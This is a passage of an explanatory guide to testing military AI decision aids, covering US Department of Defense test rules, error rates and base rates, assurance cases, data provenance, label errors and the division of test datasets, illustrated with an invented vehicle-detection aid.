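# Testing military AI decision aids responsibly: operating ranges, predictable results and the questions testers must ask

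## What military testers do and why learned systems are hard to test

A military AI decision aid is a system that gives a person a detection, ranking, forecast or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use these aids to find objects in aerial imagery, rank possible targets and propose courses of action. The operator may overrule the aid, but may have little time and no other view of the scene, so the unit can easily act on the aid's mistakes.

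Militaries test and evaluate a system to learn how it behaves before people rely on it. Testing means gathering data on its behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. For example, a test might show that an aid found 90 of 100 trucks. Whether that is enough depends on the mission and on a standard that somebody has to set. Most public documentation on testing and evaluating military AI comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense now publishes under the name Department of War.

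### Developmental and operational testing

The United States divides military testing into two kinds. The first, developmental testing, takes place while a system is being designed and built, and both contractors and government testers carry it out. Its purpose is to give feedback on the system's design and capabilities before initial production or deployment, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Engineers use the results to decide what to fix, and the programme office uses them to judge whether the contractor has met the contract's specifications.

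Only the government conducts operational testing, which aims to establish whether people can accomplish a mission with a system. The Department of Defense's general rule for this testing, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), requires trained operators to use a version of the system that represents what troops will receive, in realistic conditions that include extreme weather and enemy threats. The results inform the decision to begin full production or to deploy the system.

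Each military department has its own test organisations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. Two Pentagon offices sit above them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports independently on the results. Neither office runs the programmes being tested. A separate official, the milestone decision authority, considers the test reports when deciding whether a programme moves to its next stage.

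Aircraft have traditionally gone through developmental testing and then operational testing, according to a chapter by an expert committee on the US Air Force in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both is cleared for fielding, and testing winds down as it reaches full capability.

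The committee judged that this sequence fails when the Air Force applies it to AI. A deployed model is certain to meet conditions that its training data did not contain, so testing never finishes. Its developers must keep monitoring it, retraining it and testing each new version against both the old conditions and the new ones. The committee relied on briefings from Air Force test leaders and a small number of AI projects, so its view is an expert judgement, not a measurement of how often bad models pass under the old sequence. The reasoning is still sound, because a pass certifies one version of a model and retraining produces another. Policy has only partly adapted. GAO found in late 2025 that the policies for the acquisition routes that account for most of the Pentagon's weapons spending largely lacked repeated rounds of testing, early involvement of testers and continuous feedback from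 users. The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices.

### The rules in force

The main American rule for operational testing of AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems to the general instruction of the same date. It concentrates on supervised learning, the technique behind most image-recognition aids, and excludes generative AI. The manual's definitions support applying it to aids that only advise, although one clause on its scope mentions AI capabilities that "enable autonomous decision-making" and could be read to exclude them. The manual defines AI to include systems that make predictions or recommendations, and it counts any tool that runs even partly on AI as an AI-enabled system.

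Not every aid now in use has gone through these procedures. DOT&E, the operational test office, explains on its question-and-answer page, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, that the new rules are not retroactive. They apply to new programmes and to those that update their master test plan.

The corresponding document for developmental testing is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). GAO notes that the Pentagon's test policies require a course of action, while its guidance is generally optional. A programme manager can therefore ignore the guidebook without breaking a rule, but needs grounds to depart from the manual and, for programmes on the Pentagon's oversight list, also needs the operational test office's approval.

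Both documents were still current in 2026, as far as the public record shows. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries as late as 10 July 2026, gives the manual's original date and no change number. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose newest entry dates from 8 April 2026, lists no new general instruction on test and evaluation. That log is incomplete, since it omits the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), a February manual on cyber testing. But that manual cites Instruction 5000.89, the general test instruction of 2020, as its authority, which suggests that the 2020 instruction's parts on developmental testing remained in force. The instruction of December 2024 had already superseded the parts on operational testing.

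Military testing may still change. GAO reports that in November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. Some months earlier, he had told the operational test office to cut staff.

### From sensor to decision

In an invented example, an aid helps an analyst look for military trucks in video from a surveillance drone. The camera delivers frames 3,840 pixels wide. To keep up with the video, software in the ground station shrinks each frame to a width of 640 pixels, so a truck that was 36 pixels long becomes 6 pixels long. The smaller frame goes into the model, the component whose behaviour developers have fitted to data. The model outputs boxes around possible trucks, each with a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then discards every box that scores below a threshold, such as 0.6, and draws the rest on the analyst's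 screen. The analyst confirms or rejects each box. A commander then decides how to respond to the confirmed trucks, for example by continuing to watch, sending a patrol, attacking or doing nothing.

Errors can enter at every step. Haze may blur the frame, and shrinking the frame may remove detail that the camera recorded. The model may give a haystack a score of 0.8, or give a real truck 0.58, which is too low for it to be shown to the analyst. The analyst may miss a correct box on a crowded screen or, when tired, confirm a wrong one because the machine drew it. Other aids start from a database of reports or supply records, where old or missing entries can cause errors as haze does here.

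A test of the model alone covers only one part of the system. The Department of Defense manual makes such tests optional but requires tests of the model inside the complete system, with its operators. Testers must also consider that a model compressed to run on a small computer in the field may behave differently from the laboratory version. Many systems contain several models, each with its own training data, and the manual directs testers to examine their combined results as well.

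### Why a fitted model is hard to test

In supervised learning, developers start from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an image, with a label that states the right answer, such as "truck" or "no truck". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training program compares the model's answers with the labels, computes a penalty for the errors, adjusts the parameters slightly so that the penalty falls, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that make the average penalty

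(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

small, where xᵢ is one of n inputs, yᵢ is its label, f is the model and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Nothing in the sum refers to an input outside the n examples. That the model will also do well on new images is a hope, often a justified one, and testers have to check it.

Unlike a fitted model, conventional software has rules that a programmer wrote down and a tester can read. If the rule is to sound an alarm above a speed of 50, the tester can try 49, 50 and 51. The same is true of older forms of AI with hand-written rules, such as expert systems, which the Department of Defense guidebook calls "just software" from a tester's point of view.

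The guidebook lists five reasons why comprehensive testing of the traditional kind is no longer feasible for many AI components:

- the inherent unpredictability of a model's outputs in practice
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- the complexity and opacity of some models
- the high number of dimensions in which their parameters can vary
- the complex dependence of the output on the training data

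The list records a consensus among the department's testers rather than experimental results. Its items are related and are easier to follow in order of cause and effect.

The first difficulty is that a learned system depends on its training data. Suppose nearly all the photographs of trucks in the example's training set came from deserts. The aid may then respond to sand as much as to trucks, and may miss trucks in a forest. Testers who know where the photographs were taken will test the aid in forests, but others have no particular reason to.

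Such a fault is hard to find by inspection because learned models have so many parameters. Computer vision models can have hundreds of millions. In a statistical model with a handful of coefficients, an engineer could check whether each had a sensible sign and size. The parameters of a learned model generally have no such simple interpretation, which is much of what people mean when they call a model opaque. An opaque model can also be right for a bad reason, and counting its right and wrong answers will not reveal this.

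Testers can directly observe how sensitive a system is to small changes. A slight blur that no analyst would notice might lower a truck's score from 0.65 to 0.55. With the threshold at 0.6, the box around the truck would disappear from the screen.

Learned systems can be unpredictable in two ways. First, nobody can state beforehand what answer a model will give to a new image, even though many image models, once trained, always give the same answer to exactly the same image. Second, training often involves chance, and the Department of Defense manual warns that several training runs on the same data may produce different models. In both cases testers have to work with rates and ranges, because the rate of errors over a thousand outputs can be quite stable even when a single output cannot be predicted.

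Together, these difficulties make test results a weaker guide to how a system will perform in untested conditions. An engineer who has tested a radio at −20, 10 and 40 degrees can predict with some confidence how it will work at 25, because the physics in between is well understood. An image model's success at noon and at dusk is much weaker evidence that it will work in afternoon haze. Testers also cannot try every input, since a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Conventional programs can also have enormous numbers of possible inputs, but testers can read their written rules to see which inputs the program treats alike.

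Frequent changes to AI systems also make testing harder, because after each change testers must work out which earlier results still hold. The Department of Defense recommends that testers join a project from the beginning, help to write testable requirements, and use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour, alongside physical trials. It also recommends taking test results into account when planning how troops will use the system. This last suggestion may be the most practical, because if testers cannot vouch for the truck aid in forests, troops can avoid using it there.

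### Five ethical principles and the limits of a test

Since February 2020 the Pentagon has had five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense manual requires evaluators to consider these principles when they judge whether a system is effective and suitable. Every test strategy must also document how the system conforms to them in the context of its mission. The manual refers testers to an online toolkit for details. The table draws on the manual's definitions and the tests of operators it prescribes. The last column is inferred from the nature of the questions.

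| Principle | What a tester can measure | What a tester cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | How often trained operators catch wrong advice, and whether they have the time and information to do so | How much judgement and care a decision deserves, and who answers for it |
| Equitable | Differences in error rates between regions, groups of people or types of vehicle | Which differences are unfair, and how many false alarms on civilian lorries one missed military truck is worth |
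| Traceable | Whether staff can trace an output to a model version and its training data, and whether operators can explain the aid's limits | How much understanding is enough for each job |
| Reliable | Accuracy, consistency and recovery from faults within the stated uses | Which uses to permit and what error rate to accept |
| Governable | Whether operators notice unintended behaviour, and how fast they can switch the aid off or return to an older version | When a unit should give up the aid in the middle of an operation |

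Some of the principles are much easier to test than others. "Reliable" is close to a test specification because the manual's definition requires explicit, well-defined uses and testing within those uses over the whole life of the system. "Responsible" is much harder to test. The manual defines it as AI capabilities and personnel that exercise appropriate judgement and care "in a responsible manner", which is circular and implies that software can exercise judgement. A tester can apply this definition only to the people, by measuring whether the aid leaves them able to exercise judgement.

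The right-hand column belongs to others because of how the department divides authority. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation advises and reports, acquisition officials decide what to buy, and commanders decide when to use it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that warfighters will be responsible for determining when to deploy AI-enabled systems. A good test report can show a commander that the truck aid misses one truck in ten at dusk, but the commander must still decide whether to act on it then.

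The principles were still in place in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, although the department's AI strategy of that year gives priority to speed. The department also has six "tenets" for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memorandum, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the subject, stressed in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that a memorandum is weaker than a department instruction. The test manual is therefore important, because it turns the principles into something a programme must document.

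How much of this happens in practice is uncertain. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and most reported at least first steps towards the tenets. But four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, testers evaluate systems against their requirements. If those requirements leave out monitoring or the ability to switch the system off, testers may have no criterion for failing a system that lacks them, however good their data.

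## Turning a mission into claims a test can settle

A programme to build a decision aid may begin with a sentence such as "it helps analysts find vehicles". No test can refute that sentence, because it gives no number of vehicles, no time limit and no comparison. Testers and future users have to replace it with claims that a test could show to be false. They should do this before the developer trains the model, because the claims determine what it should learn to do.

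From here on, the example is a broader version of the truck aid in the first section. It marks military vehicles of every kind in overhead images for an analyst in an invented brigade. Each day the brigade's drones photograph an area in which ordinary software picks out 10,000 objects. About 100 of these are military vehicles, and the rest are things like cars, sheds and haystacks. The analyst gets an alert, a box on the screen, for each object that scores above the threshold.

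### From the decision to the tolerable error

What a test must show depends on the decision the aid informs. In the example, the analyst reports confirmed vehicles to the brigade's commander, who decides where to send a drone for a closer look. A wrong report wastes a flight. If the commander used the same reports to aim artillery, a wrong report could kill civilians, and the aid would have to meet a much stricter standard. The Department of Defense manual therefore tells operational testers to study the whole task, including what the people and the machine are meant to do, how they will do it and what might stop them.

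Testers also need to know who acts on the output. The analyst can compare the alert with the image, but the commander may see only a line in a report, with no sign that a machine suggested it. In that case, only the analyst can catch a false alert before it affects the brigade.

The manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of errors, which depend on the type of error. An analyst loses perhaps 30 seconds to a false alert. A missed vehicle is harder to recover from, because the analyst has no reason to look at an empty patch of screen, and a patrol may later encounter a tank that nobody reported.

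Testers next need to find out how the brigade manages without the aid. Suppose the analyst has three hours a day for these images and can search a quarter of them by eye in that time. The analyst will then see only about 25 of the 100 military vehicles, so even a poor aid could be an improvement.

The Department of Defense guidebook advises against turning this comparison directly into a requirement, such as "detects targets as well as humans", because the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean the best analyst or the average one, at their typical or peak performance. Human performance also varies, especially on the kinds of task that programmes give to AI. A programme can avoid much of this problem by measuring its own analysts once, on stated images and within a stated time, and writing the resulting number into the requirement.

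Only then can anyone say which error rate is tolerable. Suppose the commander accepts that the aid will miss 10 of the 100 military vehicles. The analyst, at 30 seconds per alert, can check 360 alerts in three hours. The brigade now has two requirements that a test could show the aid to fail:

- The aid marks at least 90 of every 100 military vehicles.
- It produces no more than 360 alerts per 10,000 objects.

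Neither number comes from the technology. The guidebook notes that developers generally cannot determine the acceptable limits of error themselves, and testers cannot either, although they can show the commander the trade-offs of each limit.

A requirement must also be feasible to test. "The aid never marks an ambulance" is clear, but no finite number of images could prove it. "The aid marks fewer than one ambulance in 1,000" is testable in principle, if the programme can obtain several thousand images of ambulances. According to the guidebook, testers should check whether such a test is feasible before anyone adopts the requirement. The guidebook also treats the use of AI as a design choice, which should be left out of the requirements. The brigade needs to find vehicles in three hours, and a conventional program or a second analyst might meet that need equally well.

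### Precision, recall and rare targets

Testers describe a detection aid's errors with a few standard rates. Recall is the share of real military vehicles that the aid marks. The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that it marks by mistake. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, which the analyst experiences as the chance that the next alert is worth the time.

Suppose the developer reports a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The aid would mark 95 of the 100 military vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 other objects. The analyst would therefore receive 590 alerts with a precision of about 16%, meaning that about five in six are false.

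The cause is the base rate, the share of military vehicles among all the objects. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

When b is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, because a low false-positive rate across a very large group can flag more objects than a high recall across a small one. The table shows the results for one aid, with a fixed recall and false-positive rate, on different mixtures of 10,000 objects.

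| Military vehicles among 10,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of military and other objects can therefore accurately report a precision of 95%, even though the analyst will see only 16% in use. To predict precision in use, testers need to estimate the base rate of military objects in the area where the brigade will fly, and they should recalculate when the brigade moves.

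A precision of 16% can be acceptable. If the analyst could check every alert, the brigade would find far more vehicles than the 25 or so it can find by eye. But checking all 590 alerts takes almost five hours and the analyst has three, so the aid fails the second requirement. To pass with the same recall, it would have to produce no more than 265 false alerts, which means roughly halving its false-positive rate to 2.7%.

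Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, would have hidden the problem. The aid is right about 95 military vehicles and 9,405 other objects, so its accuracy is 95%. An aid that never marked anything would score 99%. In a more extreme example from the Department of Defense, a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack is almost perfectly accurate but useless.

Developers often combine precision and recall into one figure, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The score weights both equally, which few commanders would do. Suppose one aid finds 80 of 100 vehicles with 120 false alerts, and another finds 40 with 10 false alerts. Both have an F1 score of 0.53. A commander who fears an ambush would want the first aid, while one with a single drone to send might prefer the second, because 80% of its alerts are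 correct, compared with 40% for the first.

The brigade can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 might reduce the alerts to 91 true and 198 false. The analyst could check all 289 in under two and a half hours, and the aid would meet both requirements with no change to the model. Testers plot these trade-offs on a receiver-operating characteristic curve, with recall on one axis and the false-positive rate on the other. The curve often has a bend, or "knee". The guidebook warns that the knee may be the wrong setting for the mission, even if it looks like the natural compromise, because its position reflects the model's abilities and not how much each kind of error harms the unit.

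### When the training goal differs from the commander's

Changing the threshold can correct only part of a mismatch between the model and the mission, because the developer has already built a preference between errors into the training. The training program's only measure of which outputs are desirable is its objective function, the number it is designed to improve. The average penalty in the first section is one example.

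A developer can meet a contract in full and still deliver a system that troops cannot use. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-agent detector that samples the air at intervals. The contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, so the developer penalises missed attacks heavily in training. The model learns to raise the alarm on slight evidence, and false alarms may become so frequent that troops cannot use the detector. If it took a sample every ten minutes and raised a false alarm on 5% of clean samples, a unit would have about seven false alarms a day.

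Including both errors in the objective function does not settle the matter, because the developer must still choose their weights. Suppose a missed attack costs M and a false alarm costs F, and the probability of an attack, given the latest sample, is p. Staying silent has an expected cost of p·M, and sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)·F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M).

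If the developer assumes that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should sound when the probability of an attack reaches about 0.1%. A commander who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad would want it to sound at about 5%. Most commanders have never stated such a ratio, but testers can estimate it by asking, for example, how many extra false alarms the unit would accept to catch one more attack.

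Aids that forecast quantities raise the same problem. Suppose two models predict how many days a unit's fuel will last. Over four forecasts, one is wrong by 1, 1, 1 and 9 days, and the other is wrong by 4 days each time. The first has the smaller average error (3 days against 4), but the second has the smaller average squared error (16 against 21) because squaring gives large errors more weight. If the unit keeps a five-day reserve, only the first model's 9-day error could leave it without fuel. The guidebook notes that developers can often accept a somewhat worse average to avoid extreme errors, but they need to know that the reserve is five days.

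The detector example is invented, so it shows how a mismatch can arise but not how often, though the guidebook calls the problem common. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations, and it favours revising the measures as a project goes on. *Testing and Evaluation*, a self-assessment page from the Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, asks programmes whether their measures suit both the task and the operational context, and whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability.

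Revising measures is sensible, since a team may learn halfway through that analysts care about something nobody measured. But a team that is free to change its measures at any time can also drop the ones its system fails. A reasonable compromise is to let the team change measures between rounds of testing, with a written reason, but not between a test and its evaluation.

### The tester's list of questions

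The guidebook organizes its advice into a list of questions in four steps, from the data to the fielded system. The table condenses these questions and adds what someone must decide about the vehicle aid before testers can answer them.

| Step | Questions | What the brigade or programme must settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The data | Do the data cover the conditions of use and represent them statistically? Did the developers extract, transform and normalise them properly? Do any synthetic (artificially made) data resemble real data? Has anyone checked for poisoning, meaning deliberate corruption? Are there enough data for separate training, validation and test sets, and is the division defensible? Does the contract give access to all of them? | Where, when and with which camera the brigade will fly |
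| 2. The model | Did training settle down without large swings? Does the model do much worse on test data than on training data? Do its accuracy, precision and recall suit the mission? Which inputs drive its outputs? Can formal methods help? Do documents trace how it came to behave as it does? Which of its states could be hazardous? How does it respond to small changes and unfavourable inputs? | The limits of 90% recall and 360 alerts |
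| 3. The whole system | Did users help to define the measures of performance? Do the planned tests cover the full intended use, including worst cases, work with operators, links to other systems and cyberattack? Can operators tell when to trust the system? Can a monitor catch bad behaviour while it runs? Which data will the safety documents need? Are the test sites and simulations good enough? | The analyst's three hours, and what happens to a confirmed alert |
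| 4. The system in service | Can staff detect drift, a change in the inputs or in their relation to the right answer? Which measurements will show that the model needs retraining? Will the people, tools and money for retraining and retesting still be there? | Who records missed vehicles, and who receives the record |

The full list has 31 questions, some with several parts, and the Department of Defense does not expect every programme to answer all of them. The vehicle aid programme can skip the questions on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and on clustering, in which a model sorts unlabelled data into groups.

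The order of the list can mislead because it starts with the data, and nobody can say whether images cover the conditions of use until the brigade has described those conditions. The question about users' part in defining the measures appears only in step 3, after the developer has trained the model, but a programme should answer it first. It should also settle access to the data before it signs the contract, because a contractor may regard the data as its own and charge for them later.

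Another weakness is that the questions set few thresholds. One question is whether the model did "substantially" worse on test data, but the list doesn't define how large a substantial difference is. A programme could work through all 31 entries without naming a result that would count as failure. The list is best used to find missing evidence, and another document has to connect the evidence to a verdict.

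### Writing an assurance case

An assurance case can make that connection. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose that the Pentagon define an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Several of them work in the Pentagon's AI office. In their framework, the main claim to support about any system is that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks.

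Engineers in the nuclear, rail and oil industries have long written such documents about safety, called safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that their form of argument comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In Toulmin's scheme, data support a claim, and a warrant gives the reason why they do. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier states how strongly the claim holds, and rebuttals list the exceptions. For the vehicle aid, the data might be that it marked 460 of 500 military vehicles in a test, and the claim that it will mark at least 90% in use. The warrant is that the test images resemble those the brigade will take, and the backing is the record of where the test images came from. The qualifier depends on the size of the test (discussed in a later section), and a rebuttal might be "unless the vehicles are under camouflage nets". The warrant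 is usually the weakest part, and a report that gives only the 92% recall leaves it out.

Hawkins uses an insulin pump to show how to write a case. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and each term in it points to a document. The design document identifies the pump, the user's guide and treatment guidelines define routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Hawkins then divides the argument by hazard, with separate parts for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

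The same method turns "helps analysts find vehicles" into a top claim for the invented aid. The claim is that one analyst using version 1 of the aid can, within three hours, report at least 85 of every 100 military vehicles in daylight images from the brigade's drone camera, with no more than one report in ten wrong. Five smaller claims support this claim.

| Claim | Evidence to collect | Finding that would defeat the claim |
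|---|---|---|
| The aid marks at least 90 of every 100 military vehicles | A test on images that the developer has never seen | Recall below 90%, or a common type of vehicle that the aid mostly misses |
| It produces no more than 360 alerts per 10,000 objects | A run over whole days of unsorted images, with military vehicles as rare as in real use | More than 360 alerts on an ordinary day |
| The analyst confirms at least 95% of the true alerts and no more than 9 of 270 false ones | A trial with the brigade's own analysts at their normal pace | Analysts accept civilian lorries because the aid has marked them |
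| The brigade uses the aid only in the conditions that testers have covered | Written limits, and checks that operators know and follow them | The aid runs on night images without a warning |
| The first three claims stay true after every update | A repeat of the tests on each new version | A new version that breaks any of the limits |

Writing the case shows that the analyst must reject about 97% of the aid's false alerts, a requirement nobody had stated. If the aid marks 90 vehicles and the analyst confirms 95% of them, about 85 reach the commander, as the top claim requires. But the aid may also produce 270 false alerts, and the analyst can let through only nine of these if no more than one report in ten is to be wrong. Testing whether a tired analyst can do this requires testing people and the aid together. Without the case, the programme might have tested the model thoroughly but left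 this out.

Hawkins also recommends separating two kinds of argument. The risk argument covers why the system is safe, and the confidence argument covers why a reader should believe the evidence, for instance because qualified people labelled the test images. Cases that mix them tend to become long and rambling, and the reader loses sight of the hazards.

### The danger of paper safety

The best-known warning against such cases is the Royal Air Force's loss of Nimrod patrol aircraft XV230 in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and had missed the key dangers. According to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary of the review by the consultancy Risktec, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became paperwork that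 confirmed their belief.

A programme office with a promised delivery date could easily do the same with an AI aid. The engineer Nancy Leveson, whose criticisms Hawkins reports, argues that the method encourages confirmation bias, because authors start from the claim that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. Authors who write the case after the design is finished are also under pressure to reach the expected answer. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

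Defenders of the method reply that the fault lies in how people use it. Haddon-Cave himself concluded that a properly prepared case would have saved XV230. Hawkins proposes that authors stop after each step of the argument, look for reasons why it might be false and deal with what they find, before independent reviewers examine the whole. Kapusta and colleagues have a programme write down its claims, the types of evidence it will accept and the rules for review before it begins its assessments.

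Writing the case before the trial gives some protection where claims contain numbers. If the case sets a limit of 360 alerts and the trial produces 590, the case fails. An author who writes the case afterwards can set the limit at 600. The third column of the table has a similar purpose, since it lists what testers can look for to prove the programme wrong.

A programme that states its claims early can still choose easy ones. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues leaves system developers to decide what level of performance or risk is acceptable, so a developer could choose limits that its model already meets. Independent reviewers therefore need to examine the limits before testing starts, as well as the results afterwards. They also need the time and standing to object, which the staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office could threaten.

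Nobody has good evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. Sujan and colleagues (2016), who looked at safety cases in several industries, noted that studies had pointed to a lack of evidence that they are effective as a regulatory tool. *Safety Cases* likewise finds very little research on whether the method as a whole works, despite a large literature on how to structure and review the documents. Hawkins's pump example demonstrates his procedure but does not measure its effect. Support for using the method on military AI therefore rests mainly on reasoning. An assurance case requires a programme to state what would count as failure and lets an outsider see which inference is weak, but completing one should not raise anyone's confidence beyond what the tests inside it support.

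## Tracing where the data came from

The assurance case for the vehicle aid depends on a warrant that nobody has checked yet, that the test images resemble those the brigade will take. To check it, testers need data provenance, the record of where data came from, who collected and labelled them, when and why they did so, and how the data were changed afterwards. They need the same record for the training images.

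### Reading a data card

Developers summarise provenance in a data card, a short document that accompanies a dataset. The Department of Defense manual requires test strategies to include these cards. According to the department's guidebook, a card should ideally give the source of the data and a contact, why and when the data were collected, examples of items and labels, every transformation, any synthetic items, and known limits or risks. Auditors should also ask who labelled the data and how, and who holds the legal rights, since those rights determine who may inspect the files.

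A card for the invented vehicle aid might look like this.

| Entry | Content of the card | What a tester can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 40 drone flights over two desert ranges: 28 by the army, 12 bought from a mapping company | Forests and towns are missing |
| Purpose | The army recorded convoy exercises, and the company surveyed roads | Most vehicles are on roads, so the aid may respond partly to roads |
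| Date | April to June 2023 | There is no real snow, and no vehicle type that entered service later |
| Items and labels | 8,000 frames with 12,000 boxes around 75 different military vehicles; everything outside a box counts as background | Each vehicle appears 160 times on average, so the variety is much smaller than the number of boxes suggests |
| Labellers | Four contractors, one per frame, who corrected boxes drawn by software; a second labeller checked 400 frames and disagreed about 8% of the boxes | At least one labeller is wrong in each disagreement, and both may share other errors |
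| Transformations | Software shrank the frames from 3,840 to 640 pixels in width, and staff deleted 900 blurred frames | The images contain less haze and camera shake than the brigade will meet |
| Synthetic items | 1,000 further frames with computer-drawn trucks on snow | Any claim about snow rests on artificial images |
| Known gaps | No night images, and no vehicles under camouflage nets | The operators' instructions should repeat these limits |
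| Legal rights | The army owns its 28 flights; the company's licence lets the developer train on the other 12 but not pass them on | Testers cannot inspect 30% of the flights unless the programme buys further rights |

The developer declared two gaps, but a tester who reads the other entries can find at least five more: forests, towns, real snow, vehicles away from roads and blurred frames.

A card is only the developer's account, so an auditor has to compare it with the files. The auditor can draw 100 frames at random and look each one up in the flight logs. If five have no matching flight, roughly 400 of the 8,000 frames probably have an unknown origin. The auditor can also repeat the shrinking step on some original frames, read the labellers' instructions and compare each licence with the planned use.

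The companion document, the model card, states a model's intended use, measured performance and known shortcomings. The aid's model card might give a recall of 92% on 500 vehicles in daylight, but a reader needs the data card for those vehicles to interpret that figure. The guidebook treats a detailed model card as a good sign of a contractor's maturity, but it is weak evidence because a supplier can describe a poor model well.

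### Errors in the labels

A label records what a person thought an image showed. A test score therefore measures agreement with the labellers, who may be wrong.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets widely used to test object detectors. Workers made three passes to mark every object they could find. Others drew boxes, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in Pascal VOC, 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI. Part of the increase comes from a change in labelling conventions, because KITTI's makers had marked some regions to be ignored. When the researchers counted only clear objects at least 40 pixels high, the number missing from the original labels still equalled 2% to 7% of those labels.

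Labellers overlooked objects much more often than they misnamed them, and most of the objects they overlooked were small, crowded or partly hidden. This is a concern for the brigade, whose trucks may be only 36 pixels long in the original frames.

Missing labels can distort a score in either direction. Suppose the aid marks 460 of 500 labelled vehicles, for a recall of 92%. If the labellers overlooked another 50 vehicles and the aid marked 15 of them, its real recall is 475 out of 550, or 86%, which is below the brigade's limit of 90%. The test would also count the 15 correct alerts as false. Penquitt and colleagues found changes in both directions on KITTI. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. With the new labels, the detector YOLOv8-L fell from 75 to 27, while the more general Grounding DINO rose from 29 to 39. On COCO, most scores fell,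 but the detectors ranked in much the same order. Label errors may therefore matter less when a programme chooses between aids than when it applies a fixed limit.

The labelling procedure can also introduce errors. Workers who saw a suggested answer tended to confirm it, an effect that reached 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO but was absent in KITTI. The contractors in the example corrected boxes drawn by software, so an auditor should have other people label a sample without seeing those boxes. Where labellers disagree, the auditor should record how many chose each label. If six people call an object a truck and five call it a shed, the aid's answer for that object is a poor basis for failing the aid, and testers can report such cases separately.

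Software can't yet replace this checking. Penquitt and colleagues compared automatic methods for finding label errors, and on COCO the best one found 51% of the errors. Only 38% of its suggestions were right.

### The four datasets and who may see them

The Department of Defense manual divides a programme's data into four sets. The last column applies the division to the vehicle aid.

| Dataset | Use | Who may see it | In the example |
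|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model; never for evaluating operational performance | Developers and testers | 28 flights |
| Validation | Checking progress and choosing settings during development | Developers and testers | 4 flights |
| Test | Measuring the capabilities and limits of the trained model | Developers and testers | 8 flights |
| Independent test | Judging how the model performs on new data in operational conditions | Testers and the programme's trusted agent, but not developers | 10 new flights that testers make over the brigade's area |

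The programme manager appoints the trusted agent together with the test organisations, and the agent helps to build and maintain the test sets.

The shared test set cannot do the job of the withheld one, even if the developer is honest. Suppose the developer builds 20 versions of the aid, all with a true recall of 88%, and measures each on the same 500 vehicles. Chance alone typically moves a measured recall by about

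√(0.88 × 0.12 / 500) ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

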